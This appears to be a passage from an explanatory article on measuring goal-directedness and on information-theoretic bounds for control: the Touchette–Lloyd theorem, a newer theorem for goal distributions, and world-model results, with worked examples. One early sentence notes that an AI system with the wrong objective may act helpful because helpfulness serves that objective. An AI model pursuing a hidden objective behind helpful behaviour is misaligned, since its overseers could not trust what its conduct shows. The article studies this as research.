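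They also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse runs away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on what the other is likely to do, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MEG doesn't capture this interaction because it treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment.

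It is also hard to tell means from ends. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if a system can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for those variables as for the target. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm similarly labels the mouse's position as the goal if the cheese is missing from the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a practical version of this concern. A capable AI system with the wrong objective may still be helpful, because being helpful serves that objective.

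Limited ability can also obscure a system's goal, because a system that fails may be unable to succeed or may not be trying. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier measures, including MEG, for failing to separate the two. It measures how fully a language model uses its abilities toward a given goal. This makes comparisons between strong and weak models fairer, but the experimenter must once again supply the goal.

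Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, but acknowledge that the classifiers may have been at fault. The experiment also used small linear networks and artificial data, so it is limited evidence about larger systems.

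## Does reaching a goal distribution require information about the environment?

A system's results can be evidence of what it knows, even when its goal is unclear. A stranger who opens a combination lock on the first try either got lucky or knew the combination, whatever their reason for wanting it open. For entropy reduction, a theorem quantifies this kind of inference in bits. Extending the theorem to goals is harder than it looks, because the most obvious extension implies nothing about the system's information.

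### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Let X be the state before a controller acts, A its action and Y the state afterward. A *blind policy* chooses its action independently of X, while a *sighted policy* can let the action depend on X. (Control engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control.) The *dynamics* give the probability of each final state for every combination of initial state and action. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

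H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

where B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve under the same dynamics, from any initial distribution. So each bit of information about the state buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. An observer can also use the theorem in reverse: if a controller reduces entropy by more than B, its actions must carry at least the excess in information about the initial state.

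The proof in Touchette and Lloyd (2004), *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treats a sighted policy as a collection of blind ones:

1. Choose one action, a, and consider only the occasions when the sighted policy takes it. The state then starts from the distribution P(X|a) and changes just as it would under a blind policy that always takes a. So H(X|a) − H(Y|a) ≤ B.
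2. Averaging over the actions gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.
3. By the definition of mutual information, H(X) = H(X|A) + I(X;A) and H(Y) = H(Y|A) + I(Y;A). Substituting these gives H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A) − I(Y;A).
4. I(Y;A) is never negative, so dropping it gives the theorem.

Their simplest example is a single random bit that the controller can leave alone or flip. A blind policy can't reduce its entropy, so B = 0. A sighted policy can read the bit and flip it only when it is 1, which always leaves 0. This uses one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy, so the bound is met exactly.

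Touchette and Lloyd also study a controller that measures a quantity and then shifts it by the measured distance from a target. Suppose a room's temperature and the thermometer's error both follow bell curves, and the temperature has three times the variance of the error. The reading carries 1 bit of information, but correcting by the full measured distance removes only 0.79 bits of entropy, because the correction adds the thermometer's error to the room's temperature. Correcting by three quarters of the distance removes the full bit. Touchette and Lloyd set the target to zero for simplicity, but any other target gives the same figures, so the thermostat stuck at 40°C needs as much information as the one set to 25°C.

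Touchette and Lloyd wrote in 2000 that controlling a system requires the ability to limit its entropy, but that limiting entropy is not enough.

### Guessing a five-digit string

*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, illustrates it with a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and the policy enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked.

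A blind policy that always enters 11111 turns 11111 into 00000 and leaves every other string alone. This removes at most one bit, the information needed to tell those two strings apart, and it removes the full bit if the computer picks only between them. No other blind policy does better, so B = 1.

A sighted policy that sees the first four digits and enters them followed by a 1 matches the computer's string half the time. The output is 00000 with probability 17/32 and each of the other 15 strings ending in 0 with probability 1/32, so its entropy is 2.83 bits. The policy therefore removes 5 − 2.83 = 2.17 bits. By the theorem, its actions must carry at least 1.17 bits of information about the computer's string. They carry 4 bits, since each entry reveals four digits.

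Much of the gap comes from the I(Y;A) term that the proof dropped. When the entry doesn't match, the output still shares its first four digits with the entry, and on average the output carries 1.89 bits of information about the action. Including this term raises the bound to 3.06 bits. But an observer who can see the actions as well as the states can usually calculate I(X;A) directly.

Changing the test is more useful. *Proof Explained* also considers starting only from strings that end in 1, and a harsher game where a wrong entry produces a random string other than 00000. In every case, the policy is the same and its actions carry 4 bits.

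| After a wrong entry | Starting strings | Entropy reduction | B | Information guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String stays as it was | All 32 | 2.17 | 1 | 1.17 |
| String stays as it was | The 16 ending in 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Random string, not 00000 | All 32 | 1.52 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Random string, not 00000 | The 16 ending in 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Entropy reduction implies that a policy has information about the environment, but the converse is false. For example, a policy that sees all five binary digits and enters the opposite of each has 5 bits of information, but it removes no entropy because it never matches them.

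### Why the comparison covers every starting distribution

The theorem doesn't compare a sighted policy with the best blind policy facing the same initial distribution, though that would be more natural, because one bit of information can then make a difference of more than one bit. Suppose the computer in the harsher game picks between just two strings, with equal probability. A sighted policy that knows which one it picked always gets 00000, so it uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. The best a blind policy can do is enter one of the two strings. It matches half the time and otherwise gets a random string, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to 3.48 bits. The final entropy under the sighted policy is 0, so one bit of information makes a difference of 3.48 bits.

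B avoids this problem because it covers every starting distribution. If the string is certain, a blind policy can match it every time and keep the entropy at zero, so B = 0 and the theorem holds. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) states the bound in terms of the difference between the final entropies of the best blind policy and the sighted one. If both start from the same distribution, as its formula appears to assume, the two-string case is a counterexample. Touchette and Lloyd's measure of efficiency divides this same difference by the information gathered. It equals 3.48 in the two-string case, although they treat 1 as the optimum.

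Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 trajectories of the *logistic map*, a simple equation that produces chaotic motion. At one setting, each step stretches a small region of states by a factor of about 1.5, so a controller needs about 0.59 bits of information per step to keep the region from growing. When the controller measured the state on a grid, the region it could maintain was slightly wider than the theoretical minimum at all four target points tested. With random measurement noise, the region was considerably wider.

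For a controller that acts several times, the theorem guarantees only that some strategy satisfies the bound, and a particular strategy may violate it. The 2019 paper therefore calls the multi-step version "very weak".

### Expected utility empties the bound

*Proof Explained* leaves open whether a given level of expected utility requires a minimum amount of mutual information. The obvious approach replaces the entropy reduction with the gain in expected utility and defines B as the largest gain that any blind policy achieves from any starting distribution. Readers who tried this found that the information term became unnecessary.

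For each initial state x and action a, let g(x,a) be the expected gain from taking a in x. A policy's total gain is an average:

gain = Σ P(x,a) g(x,a)

A policy's average gain can't exceed the largest gain available from any single pair of state x and action a. A blind policy can achieve that largest gain if we may choose where it starts, because we can start the system in that x with certainty and have the policy always take that a. So every policy's gain is at most B, whether it is blind or sighted. The inequality stays true if we add I(X;A) to the right-hand side, but it can never show that a policy has information, because no policy's gain exceeds B.

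For example, suppose a lock has eight equally likely passwords and allows one attempt, where opening it is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. Someone who has read the password gets 1, and someone guessing blindly gets 1/8 on average. But B is 1, because the maximum includes the case where the password is certainly 5 and the blind policy always enters 5. For the person who has read the password, the inequality is therefore 1 ≤ 1 + I(X;A), which would hold even if I(X;A) were zero.

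Wentworth's split of cross-entropy into entropy plus divergence shows where the information went. Applying the steps of the proof to the fall in divergence to a fixed goal distribution q gives

D(P_X‖q) − D(P_Y‖q) ≤ B_q + I(Y;A) − I(X;A)

where P_X and P_Y are the distributions before and after, and B_q is the best blind result from any start. The information terms have the opposite signs from those for entropy, so they cancel in cross-entropy. Movement toward a fixed goal distribution, the natural score for divergence, is even worse suited to this proof than expected utility, because information about the initial state lowers the right-hand side.

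According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to more general convex cost functions.

### Keeping the starting distribution fixed

A better comparison is between the person who read the password and a guesser facing the same lock, who did much worse. We can make this comparison precise by defining a *blurred* policy, which takes each action as often as the sighted policy does but ignores the state. If the sighted policy enters each of the eight passwords one time in eight, the blurred policy does too, but regardless of which one is correct.

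Mutual information is itself a KL divergence: I(X;A) is the divergence between the state-action pairs that the sighted policy produces and those that the blurred policy produces. The dynamics then turn pairs into outcomes. By the *data-processing inequality*, passing two distributions through the same process can't increase the divergence between them. Therefore

D(sighted outcomes‖blurred outcomes) ≤ I(X;A)

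This short argument, which isn't from *Proof Explained*, gives a usable bound for goal sets and utilities. Blind guessing opens the lock one time in eight, so the person who always opens it needs at least log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Someone who opens it 90% of the time needs at least 2.25 bits, by the formula for the least divergence that produces a given success rate.

For utilities, we can use the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure, with the blurred policy's outcomes as the default. Suppose a controller can only turn the eight-position dial by some number of clicks, with 8 leading back to 1. If the dial's starting position is uniformly random, it stays uniformly random under any blind policy. A controller therefore needs at least 1.62 bits of information about the starting position to bring the average position to either 7.5 or 1.5.

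### A theorem for goal distributions

Touchette and Lloyd noted in 2004 that a controller could aim to minimize divergence from a target distribution instead of minimizing entropy. In August 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail proved a counterpart of their theorem for this case. The new theorem uses the divergence D(goal‖outcome), measured separately for each initial state.

Let q_x be the goal distribution over outcomes when the initial state is x. It may be the same for every x. A policy's *loss* is

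L = Σ P(x) D(q_x‖P(Y|x))

where P(Y|x) is the distribution of outcomes the policy produces from x. The loss is zero if the policy matches the goal from every possible starting state.

By the theorem, the blurred policy's loss exceeds the sighted policy's loss by at most I(X;A) plus a correction, which is zero when the sighted policy reaches the goal exactly. The full version also allows the comparison policy to see part of the available information, such as the season but not today's weather. It then bounds the benefit of the sighted policy's additional information.

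The case of exact success has a short proof. Write P̄(Y|x) for the blurred policy's outcomes from x.

1. The sighted policy matches the goal, so q_x = P(Y|x), and the blurred policy's loss is the average of D(P(Y|x)‖P̄(Y|x)).
2. From a given x, the two policies differ only in how they choose actions. The dynamics then convert those actions into outcomes in the same way, so by the data-processing inequality, D(P(Y|x)‖P̄(Y|x)) ≤ D(P(A|x)‖P(A)).
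3. The average of D(P(A|x)‖P(A)) over the initial states is I(X;A).

The blurred policy's loss is therefore at most I(X;A). Since the blurred policy is blind, the best blind policy's loss, L*, can't be higher:

L* ≤ I(X;A)

If a policy always reaches the goal, its actions must carry at least L* bits of information about the initial state. An observer can calculate L* from the dynamics, the goal and the distribution of initial states, without seeing any of the actions.

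Unlike the entropy theorem, this bound can use a fixed starting distribution. In the two-string game, the blind policy's failures scattered over 31 strings, and all of that scatter added to the entropy. With 00000 as the goal, the loss depends only on how often the policy produces 00000. A policy that enters each of the two strings half the time succeeds with probability 1/2 from either one, so its loss is 1 bit, equal to the information the sighted policy uses.

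### Staying home when it might rain

The Dovetail fellow's first example is an errand that someone must run outdoors. It rains half the time, and the person can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay home. The errand succeeds only if the person goes out suitably equipped for the weather.

A person who checks the weather always succeeds, so the uncertainty falls from 1 bit about the weather to none about the errand's outcome. But a blind policy of always staying home also removes 1 bit, because the errand always fails. So B = 1, and the Touchette–Lloyd theorem can't show that the person used any information.

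If the goal is to succeed in both kinds of weather, the best blind policy is to go out and flip a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. It succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever the weather, so L* is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. Reliable success therefore requires at least 1 bit of information, which is what checking the weather provides. Staying home has an infinite loss, so it can't lower the bound as it did for entropy.

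(Always taking the umbrella also succeeds half the time overall, but its loss is infinite because it never succeeds in dry weather. Expected utility would treat it and the coin flip as equally good.)

The entropy theorem can also give a useful but weaker answer. Suppose a service has one of three equally likely faults. One repair fixes faults 1 and 2, and another fixes faults 2 and 3. A technician who always restores the service removes log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, of entropy. A blind policy can remove at most 1 bit, so by the entropy theorem the technician needs at least 0.585 bits of information about the fault.

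For the goal of a working service, the best blind policy chooses each repair half the time. Its loss is 1 bit for faults 1 and 3 and zero for fault 2, an average of 0.667 bits. A technician can succeed with exactly this much information by choosing the right repair for faults 1 and 3 and flipping a coin for fault 2. Adding a switch that permanently shuts the service down lowers the entropy bound to zero, because always pressing the switch removes all the uncertainty, but the goal bound stays at 0.667 bits.

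The goal can also be a spread of outcomes. Suppose a poker player wants to bet with every strong hand and with one weak hand in three, and half the hands are strong. Opponents could more easily exploit a player who always or never bets with weak hands. The player bets two thirds of the time, so the action has 0.92 bits of entropy. Always betting would reduce this to zero, so the entropy theorem again requires no information. The goal theorem requires 0.46 bits, because the best a player who can't see the hand can do is bet two thirds of the time.

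| Task, carried out perfectly | Entropy theorem | Goal theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Errand in uncertain weather | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Three faults, two repairs | 0.585 bits | 0.667 bits |
| Three faults, two repairs and a shutdown switch | 0 bits | 0.667 bits |
| Poker player's mixture | 0 bits | 0.46 bits |

In each of these tasks, the amount of information given by the goal theorem is also enough to perform the task perfectly. This makes the bound far more useful than one that a shutdown switch can reduce to zero, although that amount won't always be enough, since the dynamics can hide differences between actions.

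### Finding the best blind policy

The answers above are easy to find by hand because there are so few actions. For larger problems, the Dovetail work gives a procedure that starts with a blind policy that takes every action equally often, then repeatedly adjusts the probabilities:

new π(a) = π(a) × Σ P(x) q_x(y) P(y|x,a) / P_π(y|x)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, P_π(y|x) is the probability that the current blind policy turns x into y, and the sum is over all x and y. Actions that often produce wanted outcomes become more probable, especially if the current policy rarely produces those outcomes.

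With the shutdown switch, each action starts with probability 1/3. One adjustment multiplies each repair's probability by 1.5 and the switch's by zero, which gives the best blind policy. In general, with m actions, the loss after T adjustments is within (log₂ m)/T bits of L*. The method requires that, from each starting state, some action has a chance of producing each wanted outcome.

The procedure belongs to a well-known family of algorithms, one of which restores blurred images. Its practical advantage here is that L* uses only the starting distribution the policy faces, while calculating B for the entropy theorem requires searching over every possible starting distribution.

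### When success isn't perfect

The correction matters as soon as a policy makes mistakes. Suppose the person running the errand misreads the weather one time in a hundred. Their actions then carry 0.919 bits of information about the weather, and their loss is −log₂ 0.99, or 0.014 bits. That loss is 0.986 bits less than the coin flipper's. This saving exceeds the information by about 0.066 bits, so the theorem would be false without a correction at least that large.

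For a simple success or failure, the earlier bound for goal sets avoids this complication. Blind policies succeed at most half the time, so a 99% success rate requires at least

0.99 log₂(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log₂(0.01/0.5) = 0.919 bits

This is exactly the information the person has. But the goal-set bound isn't always better. In the repair problem, a blind technician who always uses the same repair succeeds two thirds of the time, so the goal-set bound for perfect success is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits. The theorem for goal distributions gives 0.667 bits because it accounts for each fault separately.

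The Dovetail fellow had substantial help with the proofs from two AI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The exact-success result follows in three steps from a standard inequality, so this help isn't a reason to doubt it. The general version has a much longer proof that treats several cases separately, so anyone who wants to rely on the size of its correction should check the proof independently.

### Knowing the state and knowing the rules

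These theorems concern information about the initial state, but a controller also has to suit the environment's dynamics. *Proof Explained* describes an environment in which one action turns every string into the same output and every other action leaves the string unchanged. A blind policy that always takes that one action removes 5 bits of entropy with no information about the string. Whoever built the policy may still have needed to know which action to choose, and I(X;A) doesn't include that knowledge.

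An experimenter can use a Rubik's cube to test how much information a machine has about its environment. Suppose the machine solves the cube reliably, and the experimenter then stops it from turning one face clockwise. Three counterclockwise turns have the same effect as one clockwise turn, so a machine with enough information about the cube could still solve it. If the machine gets stuck, it probably had less information about how the cube works than its earlier success suggested.

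Other theorems quantify this second kind of knowledge. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalize to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculate how much information an optimal policy gives about its environment. For an environment with n states and m actions, where all possible dynamics are equally likely at first, observing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward conveys n log₂ m bits about the dynamics. For eight dial positions and four possible actions, this is 16 bits, because there are 4⁸ = 2¹⁶ possible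 policies and, before anyone knows the dynamics, each is equally likely to be the optimal one.

One kind of information can be zero when the other is not. If the same action is best in all eight positions, the optimal policy always takes it, so I(X;A) is zero, but observing that policy still conveys 16 bits about the dynamics. The amount of information about the dynamics is the same for any non-constant reward, so a policy optimal for reaching position 8 conveys as much as one optimal for avoiding it.
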